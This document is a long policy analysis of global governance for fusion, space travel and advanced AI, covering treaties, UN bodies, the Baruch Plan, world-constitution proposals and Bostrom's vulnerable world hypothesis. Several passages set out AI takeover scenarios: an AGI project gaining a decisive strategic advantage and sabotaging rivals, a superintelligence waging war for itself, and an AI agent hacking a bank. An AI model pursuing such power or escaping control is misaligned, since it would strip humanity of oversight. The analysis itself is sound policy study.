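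The common heritage principle has been tested more fully at sea. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea applied it to the deep seabed and created an authority in Jamaica to license mining there and share the proceeds. The United States stayed out, partly because mining companies would have had to hand over technology to poorer countries. Governments dropped that requirement in 1994, and most rich countries then joined, but the United States still did not. By 2025 the authority had not finished its rules for commercial mining, and President Trump ordered his officials to issue American permits without going through it. The system may have prevented a scramble for three decades, but nobody could mine the seabed at a profit during that time, and the challenge came as soon as companies thought they could.

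The UN's Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, which has about 100 member countries, negotiated all these space treaties. It works by consensus, so a single member can block a decision. The Moon Agreement was the last treaty it produced. Since then it has turned to voluntary rules, such as the 21 guidelines on keeping space usable that it adopted in 2019. A working group on space resources has until 2027 to recommend principles on mining.

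In 2020 the United States and seven other countries signed the non-binding Artemis Accords, and more than 60 countries have now joined. Signatories agree that mining in space is not in itself a claim to territory, promise to share scientific data, and may announce temporary "safety zones" around their operations that others should respect. Supporters see the Accords as a practical way to carry out the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, because a country that knows where a rival is drilling can avoid spraying the rival's equipment with dust. Critics object that the United States wrote the rules outside the UN, and that a safety zone around a mine that runs for decades would look very much like a territorial claim.

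China and Russia haven't signed the Artemis Accords. In 2021 they announced their own project, the International Lunar Research Station, which they hope to have working near the Moon's south pole by about 2035. NASA is aiming for the same region, and American law has restricted its direct cooperation with China since 2011. More than a dozen countries have joined the Chinese-Russian project, including Thailand and Senegal, which have also signed the Accords. China and Russia are parties to the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, so if safety zones overlapped, each side would have to consult the other, but no body exists to decide whose zone came first.

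The parties to the Outer Space Treaty have no regular meeting. Ely Sandler, who writes on space policy, has proposed that they meet every year, as parties to the UN climate convention do. The climate convention of 1992 contained few firm duties, but its annual conferences led to the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement. Under the general law of treaties, a later agreement among all the parties counts in interpreting a treaty, so a conference could spell out what the duty of due regard requires around a lunar mine without amending the Outer Space Treaty. The parties to the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 set a precedent when they began meeting in most years from 2003, although that convention doesn't require it.

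The annual conference Sandler proposes would not stop a country from vetoing decisions. Governments never agreed on voting rules for the climate conferences, so those also work by consensus, and two decades of meetings on biological weapons have not produced an inspectorate. Most of the countries that would attend already sit on the UN space committee. The conferences would add a deadline and a way to bring in ministers, whereas the committee usually gets diplomats and lawyers. The gain would be small, but the proposal is also cheap, and neither the United States nor China would have to give up its own lunar programme.

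### Advanced AI

Nearly all binding rules on AI come from national governments and the EU. The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to assess serious risks and report serious incidents, and the European Commission can fine them up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover. The law applies to any company that offers its models in the EU, wherever it is based. In the same year the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 members, opened a convention on AI that countries outside Europe can also join. The convention exempts national security and gives governments considerable freedom in how they apply its rules to private companies.

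The UN General Assembly created two AI bodies in 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members and assesses AI's risks and benefits, somewhat as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for the climate. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting of governments, companies, scientists and campaigners. The panel's yearly report goes to this meeting, according to UN DESA's *UN moves to close dangerous void in AI governance*. At the first session, in Geneva, UN Secretary-General António Guterres set out four priorities, which IISD, a Canadian research institute, lists as safety, red lines, capacity and transparency. The next session will be in New York in May 2027.

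Neither the UN's AI panel nor its Global Dialogue on AI Governance can make rules or demand information from companies. Their main achievement so far has been getting countries to attend. Guterres said that 111 of the countries in Geneva had never taken part in such discussions before, according to UA.News' *Guterres calls for global AI safety rules*. The United States opposed the Dialogue at a Security Council debate the day before its launch in September 2025, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. The General Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against.

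In September 2026, the leaders of Norway and Finland launched a joint statement with 18 other countries and the European Commission, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They called for companies to undergo mandatory testing and independent evaluation before releasing a model, and for governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and call governments together when AI crossed certain levels of ability. The signatories included Germany, Canada, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa. By 20 November, 32 countries supported the statement, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026).

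This is the closest thing yet to an official request for a world body on AI, though it is still far from one. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the statement isn't binding, creates no agency and doesn't specify which abilities would trigger a meeting. The United States, China, Britain and France were not among the original signatories. Without the United States and China, an institution's members would have authority over few of the most advanced developers.

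Two days later Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science and technology office, gave the American government's answer. He told the Security Council that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme of control of superintelligence", according to the Turkish news site Anews. The administration had begun using "superintelligence" to mean AI in general. Kratsios had two main reasons. He thought laws should come from a nation's own elected representatives, and he advised other governments to legislate for their own people. He also considered new international structures unnecessary, because the American government was already testing new models with the leading laboratories, coordinating repairs to software flaws and applying existing criminal law to harmful uses. "A prosperous future will not be secured by a global regulator," he said, according to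 MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump's 'Superintelligence' Push to UN Security Council*.

This position has a serious case behind it. Voters cannot remove a global regulator, and governments that censor their citizens would help run it. Most leading developers are American, so American law can reach them directly, and it can change faster than a treaty. President Trump also presents AI as a race with China that the United States is winning, and the country in the lead has little to gain from rules that would slow everyone down. The administration doesn't reject all cooperation. Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'* (2026) reports that Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, saw "potential benefits" in working with allies on some threats to national security.

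But Kratsios's first reason applies only to Americans. People elsewhere also bear the risks of American models, and they can't vote in American elections. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, made this point when asked whether a laboratory should pay if its AI agent hacked a Barbadian bank. She thought it should, and that a government buying AI should have the right to switch it off. Barbados can pass such a law, but it would have a much harder time making a company in California obey it.

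The American position also has more support abroad than the UN votes suggest. Business Standard's *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech* reports that in September ministers from the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, unanimously endorsed American guidelines known as the Carolina Principles. The guidelines favour separate rules for each sector and advise against new regulators for AI. China and Russia agreed to them, as did Germany, Canada and Australia, which also signed the Norwegian and Finnish statement. The two documents do not flatly contradict each other, since a body could set standards and organise meetings without regulating anyone. Both are non-binding, and a government that signs two such texts within weeks has not firmly committed to either.

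Guterres tried again in November with a smaller request. At a summit in Bridgetown that he hosted with Mottley, he asked governments to develop a common framework for managing AI risks "within the next year", according to Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*. It would cover safety tests, basic transparency, cross-border reporting of serious incidents and independent evaluation of the most advanced models. His technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, described it as something countries could use to build their own safety systems, not a treaty or regulation. Many countries have very little to build on, and Gill cited World Bank figures showing that rich countries have 500 teams for responding to computer security incidents while low-income countries have six.

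The summit did not deal with military AI, and the hosts' declaration contains no firm promises of money. Guterres hopes to raise about $3 billion for a fund to help poorer countries, but the declaration names no donors, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit*. The article also found no evidence that Washington or Beijing had committed to the framework. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to continue the work. The framework's narrow aim gives it a better chance than the September proposal, because countries can adopt parts of it at home without waiting for the United States.

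Governments could also set conditions for access to their markets. President Emmanuel Macron of France has won the support of 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders for a Paris Call for AI Security. He argues that companies should have to accept its principles before they can sell in a country, the news agency dpa-AFX reports. This would not require a UN vote or American consent. It would work best for a market as large as the EU, which already sets such conditions, and would have little effect in one as small as Barbados.

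The UN's work on computer security is a discouraging precedent for AI rules. Its experts began in 2004 and agreed 11 norms for governments in 2015, according to the Indian Express opinion column *Donald Trump is trying to rename AI*. The norms remain voluntary, and attacks on power grids and hospitals continue. The columnist thinks most AI rules can be voluntary too, but would make four compulsory from the start: independent tests of the largest models, prompt reporting of incidents, advance notice of big training runs, and proof that a developer can shut down a dangerous system. The list is short enough to negotiate, but the countries that make and buy most of the specialised chips used in large training runs would have to agree to it.

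### How the systems compare

| | Fusion | Space travel | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | National regulators | Governments that license launches and satellites | National governments, the EU and the companies |
| What binds | National licences, and IAEA agreements on uranium, thorium and plutonium | The 1967 treaty and later conventions on liability and registration | National and EU law |
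| Who checks | National regulators, with the IAEA for bomb material | Each government supervises its own companies | The EU, some national agencies, and evaluators that companies let in |
| What is missing | Safeguards for tritium and fusion neutrons, and regulators in many countries | Agreed rules on mining, limits on conventional weapons, inspection | Any worldwide binding rule |

Space has the strongest treaty of the three but the weakest inspection. Fusion has no treaty of its own but can use an experienced inspectorate. AI governance is the newest and changes fastest, and much of it consists of companies' own promises.

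### The gaps between the systems

Some activities, such as running a fusion engine on a spacecraft, fall between two of these systems. National fusion rules assume a building on the ground, and the UN's 1992 principles on nuclear power in space cover reactors that supply electricity on board but not those that propel the craft. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 forbids nuclear explosions in space, which might rule out an engine that sets off tiny pellets of fuel one after another. An engine with a steady plasma would probably be legal, but no international body would be responsible for examining it. Nobody has built either kind, so governments have time to decide how to regulate them.

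Helium-3 from the Moon could cause another dispute. The gas can be used as fusion fuel and is very rare on Earth but present in small amounts in lunar soil. Parties to the Moon Agreement would regard it as common heritage, while signatories of the Artemis Accords would let a company sell it. Helion plans to fuse helium-3 with deuterium but intends to make its own supply, so the dispute may never arise.

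AI in orbit is the most immediate of these problems. A country keeps authority over the satellites on its register, so American law would apply to SpaceX's data centres in orbit, and the EU's rules would still apply to any model that the company offered in Europe. But regulators lack a way to check compliance. Inspectors would have no right to visit a satellite even if they could reach one, because the space treaty's right to inspect covers only the Moon and other celestial bodies. Governments could close much of this gap by examining the chips before launch and making later access to the satellite's records a condition of the licence.

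Companies could weaken rules on orbital AI, as they could a fee on orbits, by registering satellites in a lenient country. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty requires that country to supervise the company, but it sets no standard of supervision and gives nobody the power to complain to a higher body. Liability would be unclear as well. If part of an orbital data centre fell on a bank in Barbados, the country that launched it would have to pay. But if an AI agent running on the same satellite emptied the bank's accounts, Barbados would probably have no claim under the Liability Convention, which was written with death, injury and damaged property in mind.

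## Could one world authority oversee all three?

A world authority would be a single international body with power to license, inspect and punish above the level of states. It would close most of the gaps between today's systems. For example, a company could not escape rules on orbital AI by registering its satellites in a lenient country, because the same rules would apply in every country. Nobody has written a detailed plan for such a body over fusion, AI and space travel together. The closest models are an American proposal from 1946, which specified who would own and inspect what but covered only atomic energy, and a draft world constitution, which covers almost every subject but in only a sentence or two each.

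### The atomic authority of 1946

In January 1946 the new United Nations created a commission to find a way to control atomic energy. Dean Acheson, a senior official in the US State Department, asked a small panel what the United States should propose to the commission. David Lilienthal, who ran a government power company in Tennessee, led the panel, and the physicist Robert Oppenheimer supplied many of its technical ideas.

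The Acheson-Lilienthal report started from a problem with inspection. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so an inspector in a government's plant would have to guess what the government intended. The report proposed that only an international Atomic Development Authority should own such plants. Any other enrichment plant would then be a violation, whatever its purpose, so inspectors would only have to find it.

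The authority would own or lease the world's uranium and thorium mines and run every plant that made plutonium or enriched uranium. It would research atomic explosives itself, so that its staff could recognise any method someone might use to cheat. Governments and companies could do safer work under licence, such as making medical isotopes or running power reactors on fuel that the authority had treated to make it hard to use in a bomb. The panel planned to spread the plants across many countries. A government that seized the plants on its soil would gain little, since there would be others on its rivals' soil and they would have some warning before it could build a weapon.

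President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan, and Baruch changed it before his speech to the UN commission on 14 June 1946. He wanted swift punishment for anyone who possessed a bomb or bomb material without permission, seized one of the authority's plants, obstructed its staff or ran a dangerous project without a licence. The five permanent members of the Security Council can normally veto its decisions, but Baruch insisted that no country should be able to use a veto to escape punishment for these offences. The United States would stop making bombs and give up its stock only once the system was working. Acheson disliked the additions. He thought punishing a great power would mean war whatever the voting rules, so the veto clause would antagonise Moscow without protecting anyone.

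Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would ban atomic weapons and destroy their stocks within three months, then work out the controls, and the veto would stay. On 30 December the commission endorsed the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could block it. Talks dragged on until 1948, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

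Each side had asked the other to take the risk first. Under Baruch's timetable, the Americans would keep their monopoly while inspectors surveyed Soviet mines and factories, and under Gromyko's, they would disarm before anyone could check on the Soviet Union. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, a review, cites further explanations from Zaidi and Dafoe, who blame Cold War tension, secrecy, domestic politics and worries about sovereignty. The United States also exploded two bombs at Bikini Atoll within six weeks of Baruch's speech, which probably made agreement harder. Stalin had already ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, so he might have refused any version of the plan.

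Boudreaux and colleagues doubt that the major powers will agree on AI until they share some idea of what a stable balance would look like. They draw this lesson from nuclear history. The Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan as a way to make American dominance permanent. The Non-Proliferation Treaty succeeded two decades later because each superpower could by then destroy the other, and both gained from keeping the bomb away from everyone else. Zaidi and Dafoe are more hopeful, because the shock of the bomb made governments seriously consider proposals that would normally have sounded naive. Another shock might do the same, but governments' openness to such proposals after the bomb lasted only a few years.

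The method of 1946 depends on a dangerous step that is easy to see and that few people need for peaceful purposes. AI comes fairly close to meeting these conditions. An authority could run the largest training data centres itself and forbid anyone else to build one, so that inspectors would look for buildings and electricity use instead of reading software. But it would have to keep lowering its limit as training got cheaper, and eventually it would be policing ordinary offices. Fusion suits the method badly, although Carayannis, Draper and Bhaneja use Baruch's name for their fusion proposal. Its deuterium comes from seawater, and the dangerous step is putting uranium next to the reactor, which existing inspectors already know how to look for. In space, the authority would have to own the rockets, which would mean taking over SpaceX. Because launches are hard to hide, licensing them would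 give nearly the same protection and be much easier politically.

### A constitution for the Earth

Campaigners for world government have drafted a far broader plan, the Constitution for the Federation of Earth. UIA's *Preparing earth constitution* records that they worked on it at assemblies in 1968, 1977, 1980 and 1991. It would create a federation of all nations with an elected World Parliament, but no national government has ratified it. Article 4 lists the federation's powers, and Countercurrents (2018) reprints the wording that bears on the three technologies.

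| Subject | Power in Article 4 | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear energy | "Exclusive jurisdiction and control" over research, testing and power production, including the right to prohibit hazardous kinds | Whether this includes fusion |
| Other energy | Develop, operate or coordinate power systems that cross borders, and limit fossil fuels to prevent damage and conflict | Who would own the plants |
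| New technology | Assess innovations that may affect several countries, and impose whatever controls prove necessary against widespread hazards | When a hazard counts as widespread |
| Space | Explore space, and have exclusive jurisdiction over the Moon and "all satellites launched from Earth" | Mars, asteroids and spacecraft built elsewhere |

Article 4 mentions neither fusion nor AI. Fusion is nuclear energy, so a plain reading of the article would put every fusion laboratory under the world government. A company could reply that fusion belongs with the sun, wind and other "safe, ecologically sound" sources that the federation is supposed to develop, and Parliament would have to settle the dispute. *Preliminary Draft* (2018) reprints a University of Chicago committee's 1948 draft, which avoids this difficulty by making earth, water, air and energy "common property of the human race", though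 companies and countries may still manage parts of them if they serve the common good.

The federation would have the least power over AI, even though AI is the most dangerous of the three. It would have to assess AI and justify each restriction, whereas it would have full control of nuclear power and satellites. An AI system in a Texas data centre would face whatever rules Parliament thought necessary, but moving it to a SpaceX satellite would put it under exclusive world jurisdiction.

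Article 2 confines the federation to the powers that the constitution defines and to problems that cross borders. But the last item in Article 4 weakens those limits by letting it serve humanity's needs in "any and all ways" that are beyond national and local governments, now or in the future. The world government would presumably decide what is beyond those governments.

A law would pass by simple majorities in two houses. The House of Peoples would have 1,000 members from districts of nearly equal population, and the House of Nations would give each country one to three seats according to size. If the houses disagreed, a chamber of 200 counsellors would decide. With a world population of about 8.2 billion, each district would contain about 8.2 million people, so the United States would have around 41 seats in the House of Peoples. It would have three in the House of Nations, the same as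 Nigeria. Parliament could therefore shut down every American AI laboratory without a single American vote. That may be fair by democratic standards, since the laboratories put everyone at risk, but a government that rejects even a mild global regulator would hardly accept it.

Enforcement is another weak point. The philosopher Glen Martin, who leads the association promoting the constitution, describes a "nonmilitary" World Police that would use non-lethal methods as far as possible. In *Constitution for the Federation of Earth*, he doesn't explain how such a force would make a nuclear-armed state hand over its reactors and satellites. The plan depends on countries having already disarmed.

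### The Vulnerable World Hypothesis

Most governments would give up that much power only if they thought the alternative was disaster. The best-known argument that it might be has five steps and comes from Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019).

1. Inventing is like drawing balls from an urn. Most balls have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, but people can't put one back after drawing it.
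2. The urn may contain a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.
3. The world is in a "semi-anarchic default condition". States can't reliably stop small groups from committing terrible crimes, nothing dependable makes states cooperate when their vital security is at stake, and human motives vary so widely that a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.
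4. If technology keeps advancing in this condition, some set of capabilities will make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely.
5. A world with a black ball can therefore protect itself only by restricting technology or by leaving the semi-anarchic condition.

In Bostrom's hypothesis, devastation means an event at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of humanity, about 1.2 billion people today, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. He illustrates the hypothesis with the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Building a bomb turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. If it had required only glass, metal and a battery, Szilard could not have kept the secret, because he would have had to reveal the danger to persuade other physicists to keep quiet. Anyone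 with a grudge could then have destroyed a city.

Bostrom sorts vulnerabilities into four types, and the three technologies fit them unevenly.

| Type | What goes wrong | AI | Fusion | Space travel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, "easy nukes" | Individuals or small groups can cause mass destruction | AI that helps an amateur make a pathogen | Unlikely, since the machines are costly | Unlikely for now |
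| 2a, "safe first strike" | Powerful actors have the means to devastate the world and a reason to use them | A race to superintelligence, or automated weapons that reward attacking first | Possible if it made other resources worth conquering | Satellites that could track missile submarines |
| 2b, "worse global warming" | Many people each do a little damage | Many firms each taking small risks | Waste heat, at thousands of times today's energy use | Debris, though probably below the threshold |
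| 0, "surprising strangelets" | A technology has a hidden danger that nobody foresaw | A system that everyone wrongly believed to be safe | Very unlikely | Very unlikely |

The placings are a matter of judgement, but only AI plausibly appears in every row. Losing every satellite would be expensive but would not halve the world economy for a decade. Fusion fits best under type 2a, where Bostrom imagines an energy technology that makes physical resources more valuable and so gives countries a reason for conquest again. He also worries about cheaper ways to enrich uranium, and by the same reasoning a small fusion machine that could make plutonium would add to the danger even if it were a good power source.

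Whether a world authority would help depends on the type of risk. In type 0, even well-coordinated decision makers would go ahead because they wrongly believe that the benefits outweigh the dangers, and an authority could make that mistake as easily as a company. Type 2a includes cases where a laboratory releases a system it knows to be risky because a rival is close behind. An authority that restrained both laboratories would remove that pressure.

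Bostrom considers four responses: restricting technology, changing people's motives, policing individuals far more effectively, and building much stronger global governance. He thinks stopping all invention would itself be a catastrophe, but he favours delaying the most dangerous inventions and speeding up protective ones. Changing motives would help very little against weapons that are easy to make. If a million people were willing to use such a weapon, the number needed to devastate the world could be anywhere from one to a million, with each tenfold step in that range equally likely. Cutting the million to 500,000 removes about 0.3 of a step out of six, so the risk falls by only about 5 percent, the lower end of Bostrom's estimate of 5 to 10 percent.

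The remaining options are policing and governance. Bostrom describes a world in which everyone wears a neck tag with cameras and microphones, AI checks the recordings, and officers respond to anything suspicious. This would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1 percent of the world's output. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that surveillance helps only if the government uses it to prevent the disaster and does no greater harm afterwards, which seems unlikely for any familiar kind of government. It also suggests that very good vaccines could be an alternative to surveillance against a pathogen, which is a fair reply for diseases but doesn't cover every possible black ball.

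Even if all five steps are right, the argument doesn't establish the need for a world state. Bostrom calls the hypothesis an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He says almost nothing about the drawbacks of policing and global governance, and warns readers not to infer from this that they are small. The remedy for Type 1 is effective policing inside every country, which separate governments could in principle provide. Types 2a and 2b require a way to make states keep agreements they are strongly tempted to break.

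In 2006 Bostrom used the broader term "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to control its domain and prevent any threat to its supremacy. A singleton could be a democracy, a dictatorship, one dominant AI, or a strong set of global norms with effective enforcement. An AI treaty that nobody could gain by breaking might therefore be enough, without a world parliament or president.

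### World government by default

A world government might also form without anyone proposing it. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that the first project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) could turn into one. The project would have to decide whom its AI obeys, and the obvious choice is its own governing board. If the AI quickly improved itself into superintelligence, the board could gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate the world completely. It might build an automated army, disarm other countries without bloodshed, sabotage rival AI projects, and claim the resources of space while keeping everyone else out. The board could still choose to share its power, but nobody could force it to.

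An AI project could become a world authority only if AI progress were fast, long-lasting and concentrated in that project. A company is the least likely to end up in charge, because its government could see what was happening and step in. A project run by one government would have more freedom, though other countries could threaten war or withhold the parts needed to make advanced chips. A group of governments would be the hardest to stop, since its members could control the entire chip supply chain.

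Forethought still prefers the group, provided that its members are democracies, because the other members could resist any one government that turned authoritarian. It reasons that moving from one ruler to 100 million represented people widens representation by a factor of 100 million, while extending it to all 8 billion widens it only by a further factor of 80. This measure understates how many people the coalition would exclude. A coalition representing 800 million people would still leave nine out of ten people on Earth with no say over the body that might govern them.

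The note also recommends weighted votes. With one vote per country, about 100 smaller countries would each have at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States. The weights would stay fixed, because a country could otherwise multiply its votes by creating digital citizens or raising children with robots. Forethought admits that fixed weights would grow unfair as populations changed. Countries outside the project would receive large benefits and credible promises to respect their independence, giving them less reason to steal the technology or bomb the project.

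The note is a work in progress, and Forethought presents its advice as relevant only to this scenario. The advice assumes that the board can make its AI obey, which is far from certain. But it gives people who oppose a world authority on principle a reason to reconsider. If a company or a single government might otherwise win that kind of power, an authority planned in advance could be less dangerous.

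### Permanent tyranny

The most serious objection is that a bad world government might never end. Bryan Caplan of George Mason University noted on the economics site Econlib (2005) that the worst totalitarian states were fairly short-lived. Nazi Germany lasted less than thirteen years, and the Soviet Union and China killed far fewer of their own people after Stalin and Mao died. Caplan attributes this to succession, because a totalitarian state that wants to keep up with its rivals has to let its future leaders see the outside world, and what they see weakens their faith in the system. A world government would have no rivals, so it could keep its future leaders ignorant.

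In a later Econlib post (2008), he estimated a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within a thousand years and then last for a thousand or more. He admits that this is guesswork. The estimate averages over futures with and without a world government, so by his own reasoning the chance must be higher in those with one.

Giving one body authority over all three technologies would increase the danger of tyranny. AI could keep enforcing a ruler's wishes after the ruler died, which would solve the problem of succession. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case Against World Government* warns that people could not "vote with their feet" by moving to a better-run country. Control over rockets would also let the authority stop them from leaving Earth. Independent settlements on other worlds could be the outside rivals that Caplan thinks a tyranny can't survive, although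 Deudney would reply that they could also start wars.

Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded the data-analysis company Palantir, complained in a 2025 interview with Ross Douthat of The New York Times that a single world government had become the default answer to every existential risk, including nuclear weapons and AI. He fears that a tyrant, whom he identifies with the Antichrist, could win power by talking constantly about catastrophe and offering safety. His warning about motives is reasonable, because emergencies have often helped dictators. But it doesn't show that the risks are small, and Palantir sells governments software that such a ruler would find useful.

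Defenders of a world constitution reply that careful design can prevent tyranny. Herb Kahler, commenting on Caplan's post, argued that a planned world government would be safer than an empire that arose by accident, since it could divide power from the start, keep no army for a dictator to seize, and lack the foreign enemy that dictators use as an excuse. Martin points to similar safeguards. Five people from different continents would share the top executive post, without a veto over Parliament or control of the police, and an independent ombudsman would watch for human rights abuses. *Power, Justice, and Freedom. The Links between Global Democracy and Human Liberation* also defends the constitution, distinguishing power over people from the power that free citizens gain by governing themselves.

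A second reader replied to Kahler that rulers in many countries already ignore good constitutions. Officials could do so even more easily if their subjects had nowhere else to go. Dividing power between offices works best when people outside those offices can enforce the division, and a world without independent states would have far fewer people able to do that.

### Stagnation, capture and consent

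Robin Hanson, another economist at George Mason, once predicted on his blog Overcoming Bias that a first world government would fail quickly. He thought it would promise more than it could deliver, command less loyalty than a nation with foreign rivals, and leave many people vowing never to try again. He advised supporters to improve how large organisations work before attempting one. Later he worried more that a world government would succeed. In his post *Beware Competent World Govt*, he considers a world run by futarchy, his proposal to choose policies by betting on which will best achieve agreed goals. Such a government might manage its problems well enough to last. If its goal was to preserve itself and keep residents happy, it could block every rival while humanity shrank comfortably towards extinction, or forbid anyone to settle space.

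A milder worry is that a world authority would decay without competitors. One speaker in *A Brief Chat on World Government* argues that a well-built world government could survive without them, just as single cells survived before they banded together. The other replies that a government should also be competent and benevolent, and that large organisations become dysfunctional unless competitors keep them alert. A worldwide regulator could also make the same mistake about fusion everywhere, leaving no country with a better rule to copy. Britain and France now license fusion in different ways, so other countries can learn from the results.

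*Are competing nation states already in lock in*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that the world is already stuck, because any country that stops competing for power loses out to those that continue. This is a good answer to people who compare a world government with an ideal present. But countries trapped in competition can still copy one another's successes and sign treaties, as they did on nuclear testing in 1963, so the present trap looks easier to escape than a permanent world government would be.

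Capture is a more immediate danger. A company or country that captured one national regulator would still face the others, whereas capturing a world authority would give it influence over every reactor, launch and large AI system. The 1946 panel proposed spreading nuclear plants among countries to reduce this risk, and an AI authority could spread out its data centres in the same way. But software can be copied, so whoever seized one centre might obtain the entire system.

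The Earth Constitution also has a problem of consent. In notes that Ransom (2024) reposted as *World Constitution*, its organisers concede that the world's voters did not elect their delegates, because no body existed to run such an election and governments would not help. They claim to speak only for people willing to make a start, and they want to put the text to a vote of peoples and governments. That is a defensible way to begin, because somebody has to write the first draft, but it gives the constitution no authority over anyone who hasn't agreed to it. The coalition that Forethought favours would have the same weakness outside its member countries.

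### Could limits make it safe?

Forethought's main safeguard is an expiry date. The founding governments would agree to renegotiate after a fixed number of years, as the members of Intelsat, the international satellite organisation, once did. They would then know more and could use advanced AI to help design a better agreement. But a body that had gained a decisive strategic advantage by then could refuse to step down. The promise to renegotiate would be more credible if each member kept something the project needed to run, such as part of the hardware, until the new agreement was in place.

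Narrowing the authority's scope seems more promising. The authority could cover fewer technologies, since only AI clearly needs a rule that no country can opt out of, and adding fusion and rockets would give it more power without making AI any safer. It could also be allowed to forbid but not to build. The 1946 panel wanted its authority to own the dangerous plants. That was sensible for uranium, because owning a mine doesn't give anyone control of the world, but owning the only superintelligence might. A body that could inspect data centres and stop dangerous training, but had no powerful AI of its own, would be much harder to turn into a tyranny. It would also be close to the treaty that Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose, which doesn't need power over fusion plants or rockets.

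## Could a fusion breakthrough be used to win a peace treaty that also restrains AI?

Carayannis, Draper and Bhaneja (2019), in *Fusion Energy for Peace Building*, came closer than anyone else in print to joining these technologies in one plan for new institutions. They compare the first "burning plasma", a fusion reaction that keeps its own fuel hot, to the Trinity test of July 1945, the first atomic explosion. Governments missed their chance to control atomic energy in 1946, and the three hope a fusion breakthrough will offer another. They propose using the breakthrough to win a treaty against war, and Draper later extended the proposal to superintelligence. The breakthrough arguably came soon after they wrote, but no treaty followed.

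### The commission and the new Baruch Plan

The plan starts with a Global Commission for Urgent Action on Fusion Energy, which Carayannis and colleagues described in 2020. It would write a fusion version of the Acheson-Lilienthal report, the study behind Baruch's proposal. The IAEA, as a neutral judge, would review public and private fusion projects and estimate which could work and how much more money they need. A Western country with diplomatic influence, such as Britain, would co-chair the commission with whichever country was leading the Group of 77, a bloc of 134 developing countries. The model is a commission on energy efficiency that the International Energy Agency launched in 2019, which reported within a year.

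The bargain is more practical than the talk of peace suggests. Developing countries have a large role because they would be the customers. The United States can't stop China from selling them reactors, but if they owned a share of the technology, they would have a reason to respect American patents. They also control more than $3 trillion in state investment funds, mostly earned from fossil fuels, and could put some of that money into fusion. Fusion companies would gain investment and buyers, and oil exporters would gain a share of an industry that threatens their own.

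Carayannis and colleagues want the commission to start before the breakthrough because they expect navies, which don't need cheap electricity, to use fusion early. The first nuclear-powered aircraft carrier entered service in 1961, seven years after fission began to supply commercial power. They worry most about fusion-powered ships armed with railguns, which fire shells using electricity and could disable an aircraft carrier cheaply. This worry looks weaker now because the US Navy stopped developing its railgun in 2021. One of the gun's main problems was that its barrel wore out quickly, which a better power source would not fix. Carayannis and colleagues add that railguns could deflect asteroids and that fusion engines could help countries explore space together. They treat space travel as a benefit of their plan and propose no rules for it.

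If the commission's findings were good, a "Fusion for Peace" programme would follow, and then the new Baruch Plan. The IAEA would speed up the development and sale of fusion while the UN worked towards a peace treaty. This approach has little in common with the original Baruch Plan of 1946, which called for international ownership and punishments.

### The Universal Global Peace Treaty

Draper set out the treaty's contents in his 2020 preprint. The main text would commit countries to universal peace, measured by whether deaths in armed conflict fall, but it would be largely symbolic. The firmer promises are in five optional protocols, and each country would have to sign at least one.

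| Protocol | What a country promises | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not to wage nuclear, biological, chemical or cyber war, including with a superintelligence | Sanctions, then armed action through the UN |
| 2 | Not to wage conventional war on another country | Sanctions, then armed action through the UN |
| 3 | Not to declare that a state of war exists | Sanctions only |
| 4 | To negotiate an end to its existing international conflicts | Sanctions only |
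| 5 | To negotiate an end to its civil wars | Sanctions only |

Draper made the terms flexible so that many countries would join, but they are probably too flexible. A nuclear power could ratify the treaty by signing only the third protocol. It would then have promised not to declare war, but according to Draper, no country had declared war since 2012.

The version that Carayannis and Draper published in 2022 is stricter. The ban on war between countries moves into the main text, and only the promise about civil wars remains optional. They also drafted a separate 15-article Cyberweapons and AI Convention, modelled on the Biological Weapons Convention. Its members would promise never to develop or keep cyberweapons or "AGI or artificial superintelligence weapons". Both versions would take effect once 40 countries had ratified them.

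### Two kinds of superintelligence war

Draper distinguishes AI-enabled war, in which a government uses a superintelligence to dominate the world, from AI-directed war, in which the superintelligence fights for itself. A government might also attack a rival first, possibly with nuclear weapons, to stop it from finishing a superintelligence.

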